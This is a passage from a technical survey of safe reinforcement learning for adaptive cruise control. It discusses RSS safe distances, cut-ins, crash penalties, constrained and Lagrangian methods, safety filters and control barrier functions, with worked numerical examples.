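A gap smaller than the RSS safe distance is "dangerous" but is not itself a failure. The ego vehicle fails only if it does not respond properly, by starting to brake at b₂ or harder within the response time and continuing until the gap is sufficient again. The RSS paper proves by induction that a car that always responds properly never hits the car in front, as long as that car brakes no harder than b₁ and does not reverse. RSS therefore gives a formula for what the recursion would otherwise have to compute.

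The proof assumes that the lead vehicle can brake harder than the ego vehicle, but in the cruise-control model the lead vehicle brakes at 1.5 m/s² and the ego vehicle at 3 m/s². When both travel at 20 m/s and the response time is 0.5 s, the ego vehicle stops within 87 m and the lead vehicle within 133 m. The formula therefore requires no gap, even though the ego vehicle would hit the lead vehicle before stopping. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found this error and added a check at the moment when the two speeds match. With this correction, the required gap is 2.25 m. When the ego vehicle travels at 26 m/s behind a lead vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, the correction raises the required gap from 6 m to 26 m.

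The table applies the three definitions to five states. The first two result columns use the cruise controller's limits of 3 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 1.5 m/s² for the lead vehicle. The RSS column uses emergency braking, with illustrative values of 6 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 8 m/s² for the lead vehicle, a response time of 0.5 s and acceleration of up to 3 m/s².

| State | Gap | Needed for no contact | Needed for 1 s headway | Needed under RSS |
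|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, both at 20 m/s | 30 m | 0 m | 20 m | 24 m |
| After 2 s, ego at 26 m/s | 24 m | 12 m | 29 m | 51 m |
| After 3.2 s, ego at 29.5 m/s | 15 m | 30 m | 44 m | 70 m |
| Gentle cut-in, both at 20 m/s | 10 m | 0 m | 20 m | 24 m |
| Hard cut-in, ego at 28 m/s | 10 m | 21 m | 36 m | 62 m |

Under all three definitions, the first state is safe and the third is not. The definitions give different results for the second state, in which the car could still avoid contact but has already broken the headway limit and would have to brake under RSS.

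The RSS figures depend heavily on the assumed braking. If the ego vehicle could brake at only 3 m/s², it would need 62 m even in the first state, a headway of 3.1 s, which is well outside the band that Li and colleagues allow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off between caution and traffic flow. If the ego vehicle had to allow for unlimited braking by the car ahead, it would have to treat that car as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the values.

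### When another car cuts in

In the last two rows, a driver from the next lane has moved into the gap, instantly reducing the ego vehicle's gap to 10 m. The only disturbance in the car-following model is the lead vehicle's acceleration, which changes the gap gradually and cannot reduce it from 60 m to 10 m in one step. The guarantee for the safe set as defined so far therefore does not cover a cut-in.

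If the designer adds cut-ins to the allowed disturbances and lets a slower car appear at any distance, almost every state at motorway speed becomes unrecoverable in the first round. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same point with a car surrounded by others on a motorway. Nothing the car does can guarantee that none of them will hit it, and a rule against getting into that position would require it to stay parked. A usable definition of safety therefore has to exclude some behaviour by other drivers as unreasonable.

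The no-contact definition correctly treats the gentle cut-in as safe, because both cars are travelling at the same speed and the ego vehicle can drop back without a crash. The headway definition counts it as a violation, even though the other driver caused the short headway. In traffic with many cut-ins, a violation rate based on headway therefore partly measures other people's driving, and a learner penalised for each violation is penalised for some it could not have avoided.

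RSS separates the question of whether a state is dangerous from the question of who is to blame for it. One of its five basic rules forbids reckless cut-ins, and another requires a driver to avoid any accident that they can avoid without causing a different one. If two cars are side by side and one moves across, the lengthwise gap was already too short, and the sideways gap has now become unsafe too. The driver who is cutting in therefore has the first duty, which is to stop the sideways movement. If that driver carries on, the ego vehicle must brake or steer away, provided that this does not break its duties towards other cars. If it does this and the cars still collide, it is not to blame under RSS. A proof that a car follows RSS therefore does not guarantee that its passengers will be unhurt.

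Regulators have chosen a similar compromise. Under a United Nations proposal, an automated system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) simulates a skilled and attentive driver to estimate which collisions are preventable. UN Regulation 157 requires a car with an automated lane-keeping system to avoid a collision after another vehicle cuts in if the time to collision is above a threshold. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) models this rule with a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.35 s.

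In the hard cut-in, the gap is 10 m and the closing speed is 8 m/s, so the time to collision is 1.25 s. If the new lead vehicle holds its speed, the UN reference car closes 2.8 m while reacting and 5.3 m while braking, leaving almost 2 m to spare. The cruise controller, braking at 3 m/s², would need 10.7 m even with no reaction time. The collision is therefore preventable by the UN standard, but the cruise controller cannot prevent it without emergency braking. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) recommends the UN rule only for speeds below 60 km/h, so the rule would not formally apply here, but the calculation depends only on the closing speed.

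### Safety as the ability to return

Under an older definition, which uses no list of forbidden states, exploration is safe if the learner can get back to where it started. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that most exploration methods assume ergodicity, which means that every state can be reached from every other, so any mistake can eventually be undone. This assumption fails for most physical machines, such as a helicopter, which cannot fly home after a crash.

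Under one definition, an exploration policy is safe at level δ if, when the experiment ends at a random moment, a return policy can bring the agent back to its starting state with probability at least δ. The designer chooses δ. A value of 1 is usually too strict, because almost any plan carries a tiny risk that the agent will never get back.

Moldovan and Abbeel argue that sets of safe states cannot express this idea. In their counter-example, the same first action begins both a safe plan and an unsafe one. The safe plan can get the agent home with probability 0.8, while the unsafe one repeats a risky action until the agent is certain to end up in a state it cannot leave. The danger depends on how often the agent takes the risk. If a manoeuvre had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash, one attempt might be acceptable, but attempting it every half-second for an hour, 7,200 times in all, would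 leave less than a 0.1% chance of avoiding a crash. This objection applies when the designer accepts some risk. It does not affect the recursion, which allows an action only if it keeps the car in the safe set under every allowed disturbance, so repeating the action adds no risk.

In another of their examples, the agent considers two maps equally likely. Each contains a way home, but the routes differ. They count this as unsafe because a single return policy has to work without the agent knowing which map is right. Similarly, the recursion requires the controller to act before it knows what the lead vehicle will do.

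Deciding whether a safe policy exists under this definition is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that can be checked quickly but rejects some safe plans. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring 2 km² of Mars for 15,000 steps, using real terrain data. The rover could descend steep slopes but not climb them again. With no safety condition, it soon got stuck in a crater and reduced its uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 units of entropy. With δ at 0.98 the reduction was 7,680, and with δ at 0.70 it was 35,975. The safety condition helped exploration because a trapped rover learns nothing more. A cruise controller in a simulator gains less from such a condition, since a new episode starts after a crash.

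Safe exploration requires checking both that a state is safe and that the agent can return from it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) compared several methods on the same part of Mars. A rover that avoided unsafe places but ignored the way back soon reached a spot with no safe route onwards. A version that considered only whether it could return explored unsafely, because its model treated every place as reachable. The method that checked both explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach.

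A car that follows half a metre behind another at 20 m/s can also drop back to a 30 m gap, so it passes the return test while breaking any sensible headway limit. "Home" must be a set of states, such as steady following at a 1.5 s headway at whatever speed the traffic allows. The ego vehicle is not guaranteed to get back to one fixed state, such as 20 m/s with a 30 m gap, if the lead driver slows to 10 m/s and stays there. Fang and colleagues use returnability in this broader sense and combine it with a hard limit. Under their backup controller, the system may leave the chosen set for a while, but it must always meet the limit and eventually return, for every allowed disturbance.

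## Penalties and limits on average cost

Working backwards from the unsafe states requires a model of both cars. A designer without one can still penalize dangerous events and let the agent learn which actions lead to them.

### Penalties for near misses and crashes

The simplest method is to subtract a penalty from the reward. A large penalty for contact would fix Li and colleagues' formula, which gives a crash the same reward as a 3.0 s headway. But the penalty changes the value estimates only after the learner has crashed. The first update lowers the estimate for the last action before contact, and later updates carry the reduction back one step at a time. A program can replay one recorded crash many times to make these updates. In the run of full accelerations behind a steady lead vehicle, the last chance to brake came 1.3 s before contact, so the reduction has to move back about three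 half-second steps to reach an action that could have prevented the crash. Hailemichael and colleagues trained a version of their truck controller with penalties alone, and it learned to avoid collisions only after sufficient training.

A simulator for this kind of training has to permit crashes. In *SAINT-ACC*, Das and Won (2021) used the traffic simulator SUMO and set the vehicles' minimum gap to 0 m so that collisions could happen. *Lagrangian PPO*, a developer's project page on car-following, reports that SUMO's own safety checks, when switched on, overrode 99.1% of the learner's commands and that the learner came to accelerate all the time.

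Penalties for near misses give the learner an earlier signal. Das and Won include a safety term in the reward that depends on the time to collision, TTC, and a threshold T*:

log(TTC/T*) when TTC is below T*, and 0 otherwise

An earlier controller used for comparison fixes T* at 4 s, which can penalise a safer car more than one that is about to crash. With natural logarithms, a car 5 m behind another and closing at 2 m/s receives a penalty of 0.47 per step, although braking at 3 m/s² would remove the closing speed before the gap shrank by a metre. A car 60 m behind and closing at 20 m/s receives a penalty of only 0.29, although braking at 3 m/s² can no longer prevent a crash.

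Penalties can also encourage crashing. Li and colleagues' reward is never above zero, and a learner that holds a 1.0 s headway for 20 s totals −10. If a crash carried a penalty of 5 and ended the episode, crashing early would score higher. *Lagrangian PPO Reward Tuning*, from the same developer, calls this the "crash-to-escape" problem and reports that making all rewards non-negative solved it.

### The size of the penalty

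A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the return for each crash. If following more closely adds one unit of return per trip and the penalty is 100, closer following raises the expected return as long as it adds less than a 1 in 100 chance of a crash. With a penalty of 100,000, the added chance must be less than 1 in 100,000. A larger penalty therefore makes the learner more careful, but it also makes a very long gap look like the best choice, because the small rewards for normal driving hardly matter compared with the risk of a crash.

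Jurj, Grundt and colleagues (2021) provide the most direct evidence on cruise control in *Increasing the Safety of Adaptive Cruise Control Using Physics-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 65 models with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. The first number in each model's label appears to be the crash penalty.

| Apparent crash penalty | Models trained | Models without collisions | Shortest average headway among those |
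|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 5 | 4.7 s |
| 100 | 16 | 4 | 3.6 s |
| 3,000 | 16 | 10 | 2.3 s |
| 100,000 | 16 | 13 | 4.6 s |

A penalty of 100 did no better than no penalty. With a penalty of 100,000, most models avoided collisions, but more than half of these 13 kept average headways above 18 s. Of all 32 collision-free models, none followed within the 0.8 to 2.2 s range of the ISO standard. The models also differed in how the lead vehicle drove during training and in other parts of the reward, so the penalty may not explain every difference between the rows.

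The physics guidance in the title changes the gap that the learner aims for. Jurj and colleagues take it from the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula whose desired gap is

s₀ + vT + v·c/(2√(ab))

where s₀ is the gap at standstill (2 m in the study), T a time headway, c the closing speed, a the maximum acceleration and b a comfortable deceleration. With T at 1.5 s and both a and b at 3 m/s², a car at 30 m/s should stay 47 m behind a car at the same speed, but 97 m behind one travelling at 20 m/s. Unlike a fixed headway, the target allows for closing speed. In a line of cars behind a braking leader, the first car collided under the unguided controller at the hardest braking setting, 1.0. Under the guided controller, the tenth did. At 0.75 the guided line had no collisions and the unguided one still did, while at 0.7 neither collided. Physical knowledge improved safety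 in this test, but it did not remove the crashes.

Das and Won found a similar trade-off when they varied the near-miss threshold, T*. Lowering it increased both near-collisions and average speed. They then trained a second learner to adjust T* to the traffic. Its penalties, which they set through repeated simulation, were 1 for each false alarm, 2 for each missed near-collision and 10 for each crash. On a motorway with an entry ramp, adjusting T* this way led to 17.5% fewer near-collisions on average than keeping it fixed at 4 s.

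Some newer cruise-control work still relies on weighted rewards. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning With Physics-Aware Vehicle Dynamics* (Haneesh and Jisha) combines several objectives with a more physical vehicle model. *Hybrid PPO–DQN for Multi-Objective Adaptive Cruise Control in Eco-Driving* (Lee and Kim, 2026) reports that its controller drove differently in eco and non-eco modes, and attributes the difference to reward design. Outside car-following, *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports two kinds of failure among its comparison methods. One driving policy survived for 9,460 steps by almost standing still, and another had a collision rate of 33.6%.

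### A limit on expected cost

Few designers know what a crash should cost in units of comfort or fuel. Many can say how much violation they would accept. A constrained Markov decision process lets them state this directly, by recording a cost C separately from the reward R. The task is to find the policy π that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ·R(xₜ, uₜ)]

subject to E[Σ γᵗ·C(xₜ, uₜ)] ≤ b

where E is the average over all the trips the policy might produce, γ is the discount factor and b is the limit. For cruise control, C could be the length of the time step whenever the headway is too short, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the second sum is then the seconds of violation per trip.

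An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies under a cost limit of 8. The first has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, and the second has a return of 70 and a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the first, but only the second meets the limit.

Discounting the costs weakens the limit. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1 s step, a violation one minute into a trip has about 0.2% of the weight of one at the start. A designer who wants the limit to cover whole trips has to leave the costs undiscounted or discount them much more slowly.

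### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to solve the constrained problem, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), is the Lagrangian method. It turns the limit back into a penalty, but lets the algorithm find the price. If J_R is the expected return and J_C the expected cost, the learner maximises

J_R − λ·(J_C − b)

where λ, the multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. (This λ is unrelated to the one in Li and colleagues' update.) Training repeats three steps:

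1. The algorithm improves the policy for the current λ.
2. The car drives a batch of trips, and the program estimates J_C from them.
3. The program replaces λ with λ + η·(J_C − b), or with zero if the result is negative, where η is a small step size.

The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. With the two textbook policies, λ starting at 0 and η at 0.1, the learner chooses the riskier policy until λ exceeds 20/7, or about 2.86. Each round with that policy adds 0.4 to λ, so the first eight rounds all break the limit. After that, λ moves between 2.6 and 3.2, and the learner uses the riskier policy in three of every seven rounds. The average cost over those seven rounds is exactly 8, so the limit holds on average even though three of the rounds break it.

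A neural network can settle on a policy between the two, so real training need not alternate forever. But Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe the same oscillation and overshoot in practice. They note that the usual update is integral control, which reacts to accumulated error, and they add the proportional and derivative terms of a PID controller. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses this PID version. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another update rule and reports better results than the usual and PID updates in most of the settings tested.

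*Adaptive Autopilot* (Selvaraj, Vitale and colleagues, 2024) applies the Lagrangian method to car-following. The lead vehicles replay trajectories from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The paper sorts human driving into aggressive, normal and conservative styles and trains a network to predict the acceleration a driver of each style would choose. A soft actor-critic learner then receives reward for matching that prediction and for driving smoothly, and incurs a cost whenever its headway is below 1 s. The cost limit is 0.1. Under the paper's formula, with a discount factor of 0.99, a car whose headway was always below 1 s would have a cost of 100, so the limit permits violations in about 0.1% of steps.

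Drivers with the normal and conservative styles rarely come within 1 s of the car ahead, so for those styles the learner could concentrate on the reward. For the aggressive style, the cost kept a positive weight, and the car followed the human prediction less closely. The typical error was 0.282 m/s², compared with 0.043 for the normal style and 0.013 for the conservative one. An aggressive learner trained without the cost drove at unsafe headways. Selvaraj and colleagues report that the constrained learner did not violate the limit, but they also say it started to brake when the headway dropped below 1 s, so it must have broken the limit at times. The cost also does not penalize a headway of 0.5 s more than one of 0.9 s. Each recording covers only 420 m of road, about 14 s at 30 m/s, and the selected traces contain no lane changes, so the study does not test cut-ins.

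### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation tries to respect the limit at every update instead of waiting for a multiplier to rise. It lets the policy change only a little at a time and uses the latest trips to predict how a change will affect return and cost. If Δ is the change in the network's parameters, each update solves

maximise g·Δ

subject to ½·ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ and c + p·Δ ≤ 0

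Here g and p are the slopes of return and cost, c is the amount by which the current cost exceeds the limit, and H measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the policy's behaviour. The first condition keeps the new policy inside the trust region, which is the set of policies within a distance δ of the old one. The second keeps the predicted cost within the limit.

*Adaptive Cruise Control Based on Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a variant with a projection step, and chooses between three kinds of update:

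- If every policy in the trust region meets the limit, the algorithm simply increases the return.
- If only some do, it first increases the return and then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost meets the limit.
- If none does, it ignores the return and reduces the cost.

Suppose the limit is 8, the current cost is 7, and the policy update that is best for the return would add 3 to the cost. The projection cuts the predicted increase to 1. But the prediction is a linear approximation estimated from a limited number of trips, and if the true increase is 1.5, the new policy exceeds the limit.

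The 2024 study trained its controller, SFRL-ACC, in the driving simulator CARLA. The car drove laps of an urban highway with a set speed of 16 m/s, while lead vehicles braked, cut in and moved away at random. The controller observed the car's speed, the lead vehicle's speed and the gap between them, and chose a new target speed every 0.1 s. It incurred a cost for each step in which the time to collision was below a threshold, and a further cost for a crash.

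At first, the car was almost certain to crash on every lap. The average cost fell below the limit only after about 1,200 updates of 2,048 steps each, or 68 hours of simulated driving. Although the algorithm checked the limit at every update, it started from a policy far outside the limit and so did not keep the car safe during training.

The trained controller did much better, with no collisions and no drops below the time-to-collision threshold in 60 trials each of steady following, lead braking and cut-ins. A model predictive controller went below the threshold several times, mainly because it reacted late. It took dozens of time steps to begin braking after a cut-in, so the comparison partly reflects how fast its software ran. The study criticises an earlier learned controller for a 1% collision rate, but a controller with that rate would have a 16% chance of completing all 180 trials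 without a crash.

Comparisons of the two approaches conflict. The benchmark study *GUARD* (2023) found that Lagrangian methods were the safest overall on simulated robots, while methods based on constrained policy optimisation kept more of the reward but broke the cost limit more. *CARGO* (2026), which simulates cars merging cooperatively in light traffic, found crash rates of 22.7% with a Lagrangian method, 16.7% with the projection method that SFRL-ACC uses, and 2.0% with its own constraint method.

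### What an average permits

If the designer limits violations to an average of 0.1 s per trip, 99 trips without violations and one with 10 s of violation meet the limit exactly.

A crash can use less of the allowance than a long violation. In the run of full accelerations, the car breaks a 1 s headway limit 2.7 s before it hits the lead vehicle. If the trip ends there, the limit permits one such crash in every 27 trips. SFRL-ACC addresses this with a separate crash cost, but the designer still has to choose its size. If a crash counts as 1,000 s of violation, the limit permits one crash in every 10,000 trips.

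*Saute RL* (2022) shows how much costs can vary between episodes. On a simulated task in which a small car drives to a goal, constrained policy optimisation had an average cost of 16.75 per episode during training, but one episode in ten had a cost of 53 or more. A Lagrangian method averaged 16.65, and its worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 64. The PID version had a lower average of 13.72, but its worst 1% had costs of at least 83. The paper's proposed method adds the remaining safety allowance to the state, so that the policy can become more careful as the allowance runs out. Its average cost was 0.22, and at least 99% of episodes had zero cost, so the episodes with any cost must have averaged at least 22.

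Rare violations are also hard for the algorithm to detect. If one trip in 100 contains a violation and the algorithm updates λ after every 20 trips, 82% of the batches contain no violation. λ falls after each of these batches, although the policy has not become safer.

The average also depends on the traffic. Consider a policy that breaks the headway limit for 1 s after every cut-in and at no other time. It would meet an average limit of 0.1 s of violation per trip if one trip in ten had a cut-in, but would average 0.5 s, five times the limit, if half of them did.

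| Method | During training | After successful training, on average | In every trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | no limit | no limit, only a price | no |
| Lagrangian method | often broken while λ adjusts | yes, in traffic like the training traffic | no |
| Constrained policy optimisation | approximately, once the policy is within the limit | approximately, in the same traffic | no |

Training with a cost limit does not always produce a policy that meets it. In *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), three widely used constrained methods met a cost limit of 25 on the easiest level of a simulated racing task, but all three exceeded it on both harder levels, in one case with a cost of 133.

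Some methods apply the limit to individual states. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes one that learns a separate multiplier for each state, so that a safe stretch of road cannot offset a dangerous one. Another option is to limit the worst moment of the trip. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control*, explain that this is difficult with a multiplier because safe trips never lower λ, which keeps rising as long as any violation remains. The policy updates grow with λ, and training becomes unstable.

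One study tested two Lagrangian controllers on a real vehicle surrounded by simulated traffic, in lane changes, overtaking and junctions. One controller met the safety condition in two of six scenarios and the other in four, while the study's own method, which uses no multiplier, met it in all six. Each controller was trained only once and drove each scenario once, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

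### Why designers still use these methods

None of these methods needs equations for the vehicle or the traffic, which is useful when a truck's load changes. The learner only has to receive a cost when something goes wrong. The designer also has fewer weights to tune by hand. *CRLLK* (2025) gives a lane-keeping controller one limit for leaving the lane and another for collisions, and uses two multipliers to adjust the weights during training. Its tests included simulation and real-world driving.

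The methods also work with many inputs. One of Das and Won's two learners takes 13, including traffic density and ramp length. With 20 values per input, a grid for the three-number car-following state has 8,000 points, which a computer can check one by one, but a grid for 13 inputs has about 8 × 10¹⁶. A neural network can learn from such inputs, or from camera images, without a grid.

SFRL-ACC spent its 68 hours above the limit in simulation, so they used only computing time. Once training ends, the designer can switch off exploration and install the finished policy in a car. If the policy keeps learning on the road, however, a limit on average cost does not stop it from trying a dangerous acceleration.

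## Safety filters

A safety filter is a module between the learner and the vehicle that checks every action before the car carries it out. It passes safe actions unchanged and alters unsafe ones as little as possible. It can work from the start of training because it relies on a model of the car and the one ahead, not on the learner's experience of crashes.

### The nearest safe action

The learner proposes an acceleration, which control engineers call the nominal action, uₙ. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem:

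choose the permitted action u that minimises (u − uₙ)²

subject to the next state lying in the safe set for every allowed disturbance w

If the nominal action already meets the condition, the solution is u = uₙ and the filter changes nothing.

The run of full accelerations behind a steady lead vehicle can be repeated with a minimum headway of 1 s. Both cars start at 20 m/s, 30 m apart, and the learner proposes 3 m/s² at every half-second step. The filter passes the first three proposals, which bring the gap to 26.6 m, the ego speed v to 24.5 m/s and the closing speed c to 4.5 m/s. If the ego vehicle accelerated fully once more while the lead vehicle braked at 1.5 m/s², the gap would shrink to 23.8 m, with v = 26 m/s and c = 6.75 m/s. Keeping the headway limit from there would require a gap of v + (c − 3)²/3 = 30.7 m. The filter therefore replaces the fourth proposal with the nearest action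 that keeps the limit, which is braking at 1.6 m/s², although the car could brake almost twice as hard. In the worst case, this leaves a gap of 24.4 m, exactly what the car needs at its new speed.

When acceleration is the only action to choose, the safe values normally form an interval, here from −3 to −1.6 m/s², and the filter picks the end nearest to the proposed acceleration. A vehicle that can also steer has many ways to avoid the same danger, so its filter has to search combinations of steering and acceleration.

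In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) call a filter perfect if it overrides only actions that would immediately take the system out of the largest safe set. With a perfect filter, the designer can leave safety out of the learning problem. The filter makes any policy safe and leaves already safe policies unchanged, so the best filtered policy performs as well as the best safe one.

It is hard to find a safe set large enough for the machine to do its job, although finding some safe set is easy. As Hsu and colleagues point out, a robot vacuum cleaner that never moves is in a safe set, but it doesn't clean the floor. Early self-driving prototypes sometimes took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe moment to merge onto a motorway.

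A filter only has to keep the car safe, so the driving may still be uncomfortable or wasteful. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) argue that a filter is therefore generally easier to find than an optimal policy. They add that it doesn't matter where the nominal action comes from, so the same filter could supervise a student driver.

### The robust action governor

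The robust action governor, the safety module that Li and colleagues added to their cruise controller, is a filter of this form. It does most of its computation before the car drives.

A program runs ten rounds of the recursion for unrecoverable states offline and stores the result as a collection of polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. The sides are flat because the car-following model is linear and the headway limits are straight lines. Above 5 m/s, a gap is unsafe if it is shorter than the ego speed times 1 s or longer than the ego speed times 2 s. At lower speeds, the limits stay at 5 m and 10 m. In each round, the program enlarges the unrecoverable region by the effect of every possible lead acceleration, shrinks it by the effect of every possible ego acceleration and maps the result back one time step. For the 1 s limit, the first round adds every state in which the spare gap,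 d − v, is less than 0.5c − 1.69 m, where c is the closing speed. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, this threshold is 3.3 m.

Online, the filter has to keep the next state out of all these polytopes. A state is outside a polytope if it lies on the outer side of at least one face. For instance, a gap d is too long only if it exceeds both 2v and 10 m, so the region of overlong gaps has two faces, and the car is outside it if d ≤ 2v or d ≤ 10 m. The program gives each face a variable that can be 0 or 1. The condition must hold for the face whose variable is 1, and a very large constant in the other inequalities keeps them from having any effect. Minimising a squared distance with these variables is a mixed-integer quadratic program. Solving it on a desktop computer took about 30 ms on average, or 6% of the half-second step.

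The combination with Q-learning adds one operation to each step:

1. The learner picks a nominal acceleration from its grid by epsilon-greedy choice.
2. The governor replaces it with the nearest safe acceleration, which need not be on the grid.
3. The car carries out the safe acceleration, and the program observes the next state and the reward.
4. The program uses that reward to update the value estimate of the nominal acceleration, even if the car carried out a different one.

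Every drive also has to begin in the safe set, because the filter's proof covers only cars that start there.

Any other learning algorithm could supply the nominal action. An older device, the reference governor, changes the target given to an existing controller rather than the commands, so it needs a controller that already stabilises the vehicle. Li and colleagues report that changing the command directly also gives a larger safe set. A later paper, *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor*, extends the action governor beyond linear models and combines it with Q-learning and with Koopman control, which learns a linear model with more variables to describe nonlinear motion.

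### The cruise-control test

Li and colleagues trained their controller 20 times with the governor and compared it with ordinary Q-learning, under the same limits as before (3 m/s² for the ego vehicle, 1.5 m/s² for the lead vehicle and a headway of 1 to 2 s). The car never broke the limits during training with the governor, whereas with ordinary Q-learning it broke them often at first and then less often. In test drives after training, the unfiltered policy followed the lead vehicle well but occasionally broke the gap limit, while the filtered policy did not.

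Both versions began training with the controller that targets a 2.5 s headway, so the unfiltered learner's early violations were gaps that were too long, which put nobody at risk. The difference between the two versions at the start of training is therefore little evidence of the danger of exploring. The governor's first interventions presumably made the car follow more closely than the starting controller would have. The occasional violations after training are better evidence for the filter, because by then the learner was targeting the middle of the band.

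The absence of violations was expected from the proof, because the lead vehicle's speeds came from the same driving cycle that supplied the assumed limits on its acceleration. The result confirms that the software worked as intended. Training took more computing time with the governor than without it, at about 130 s per episode.

### Control barrier functions

Ames and colleagues start from a formula and need no stored collection of polytopes. A control barrier function h is a function of the state that is at least zero on the safe set and negative outside it. For a minimum headway τ, the natural candidate is the spare gap:

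h = d − τ·v

The gap d changes at the rate Δv, the lead speed minus the ego speed, and the ego speed v changes at the rate u. The spare gap therefore changes at the rate Δv − τ·u. The barrier condition limits how fast it may shrink:

Δv − τ·u ≥ −γ·h

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Solving for u gives the highest acceleration that the filter lets through:

u ≤ (γ·h + Δv)/τ

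A car that obeys this condition never uses up its spare gap, because the gap can shrink no faster than exponentially. If the spare gap starts at h, it is still at least h·e^(−γt) after t seconds, which approaches zero but never reaches it.

The constant γ sets how early the filter reacts. With τ at 1 s, a car 30 m behind another, both moving at 20 m/s, has 10 m of spare gap. If γ is 1 per second, the condition allows acceleration up to 10 m/s², more than the car can deliver, so the filter leaves the learner's command unchanged. Reducing γ to 0.1 per second lowers the limit to 1 m/s². In the run of full accelerations with γ at 1, the filter first reduces the learner's command after 0.9 s, when the spare gap is still almost 6 m.

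Some earlier barrier methods did not let h fall at all, which would prevent a car 150 m behind another from closing the gap. Others imposed a condition only at the edge of the safe set. Ames and colleagues note that this makes the command jump whenever the car reaches the edge, and the controller may switch rapidly back and forth. Their own condition is loose far from the edge and tightens gradually as the car approaches it.

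The reciprocal barrier function is a variant that grows without limit as the car approaches the edge of the safe set, as 1/h does when h falls to zero. In simulations, the version that falls to zero at the edge seemed to give smoother commands, possibly because the reciprocal version changes too steeply there.

The paper's cruise controller does not use learning. It chooses the wheel force at each moment by solving a quadratic program with no on-off variables. The force must satisfy the barrier condition exactly. The program also tries to bring the car to the driver's set speed at a given rate, but it can fall short of that rate for a penalty, so a slow lead vehicle never makes the program infeasible. To use the same program as a filter for reinforcement learning, the designer replaces the speed goal with the squared distance from the policy's nominal action.

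### What happens when the brakes have a limit

The lead vehicle's acceleration does not appear in the barrier condition for headway. If the lead driver brakes, Δv falls and the filter requires a lower acceleration. With unlimited brakes, the car would therefore keep its headway whatever the lead driver did.

The proof fails if the car cannot brake as hard as the formula requires. At the edge of the safe set, where h is zero, the condition becomes u ≤ Δv/τ. Ames and colleagues use a headway of 1.8 s and limit braking for comfort to a quarter of gravitational acceleration, or 2.45 m/s². A car at the edge can satisfy both the condition and the comfort limit only if its closing speed is at most 1.8 × 2.45 = 4.4 m/s. At a closing speed of 12 m/s, the formula requires braking at 6.7 m/s².

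The first simulation did not enforce the comfort limits on acceleration and braking. The car started at 18 m/s with a set speed of 22 m/s, 150 m behind a lead vehicle travelling at 10 m/s. It kept the required headway throughout but exceeded the comfort limits.

With γ at 1 per second, the simple formula can demand more braking than the comfort limit of 2.45 m/s² allows. Suppose the car approaches at 22 m/s and the lead vehicle stays at 10 m/s. The filter starts braking at a gap of 51.6 m, and the deceleration it demands grows to a maximum of 3.2 m/s², which a real car can easily reach. If the comfort limit is enforced, braking reaches the limit after 0.6 s, when the gap is 45 m and the closing speed is 11.2 m/s. Even with full comfort braking from then on, the headway falls to about 1.6 s instead of staying above 1.8 s.

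If the lead driver also brakes at 2.45 m/s² from the moment the ego vehicle's brakes reach their limit, both cars slow at the same rate and the closing speed stays at 11.2 m/s. The ego vehicle hits the lead vehicle at that speed four seconds later, just before the lead vehicle would have stopped. The filter's program contained a condition that rules out any such crash, but the car could not meet it.

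The remedy is a barrier function that takes the braking limits into account from the start. Ames and colleagues define it as h = d − D, where D is the gap needed for the worst case:

D = the largest value, over the time t until the ego vehicle stops, of

(ego distance covered by t) − (lead distance covered by t) + τ·(ego speed at t)

This calculation assumes that both cars brake as hard as their limits allow. The first two terms give the gap lost by time t, and the last gives the gap that the headway rule still requires. In the approach at 22 m/s behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, with both cars' braking limited to 2.45 m/s², D is 82 m, whereas the plain headway rule requires only 40 m. The force-limited filter must therefore start slowing the car much earlier, while comfortable braking is still enough.

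For the limits that Li and colleagues used (a headway of 1 s and braking of 3 m/s² and 1.5 m/s²), D is v + (c − 3)²/3 when c is above 3 m/s and both cars are still moving at the critical moment. The recursion gives the same gap, so a safe set derived by hand can match one found by computer.

Ames and colleagues call this barrier function optimal because, if drag is ignored, it describes the largest safe set. They also give a simpler function that replaces the last term with τ times the ego vehicle's current speed, as if the car needed its full headway even after slowing down. In the same approach, the simpler function requires 118 m. With either function, the simulated car kept the headway and stayed within the comfort limits. It braked earlier than in the first simulation and took longer to reach its set speed, and it stayed further back with the simpler function. A related conference paper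 reports tests of the controllers on scale-model cars.

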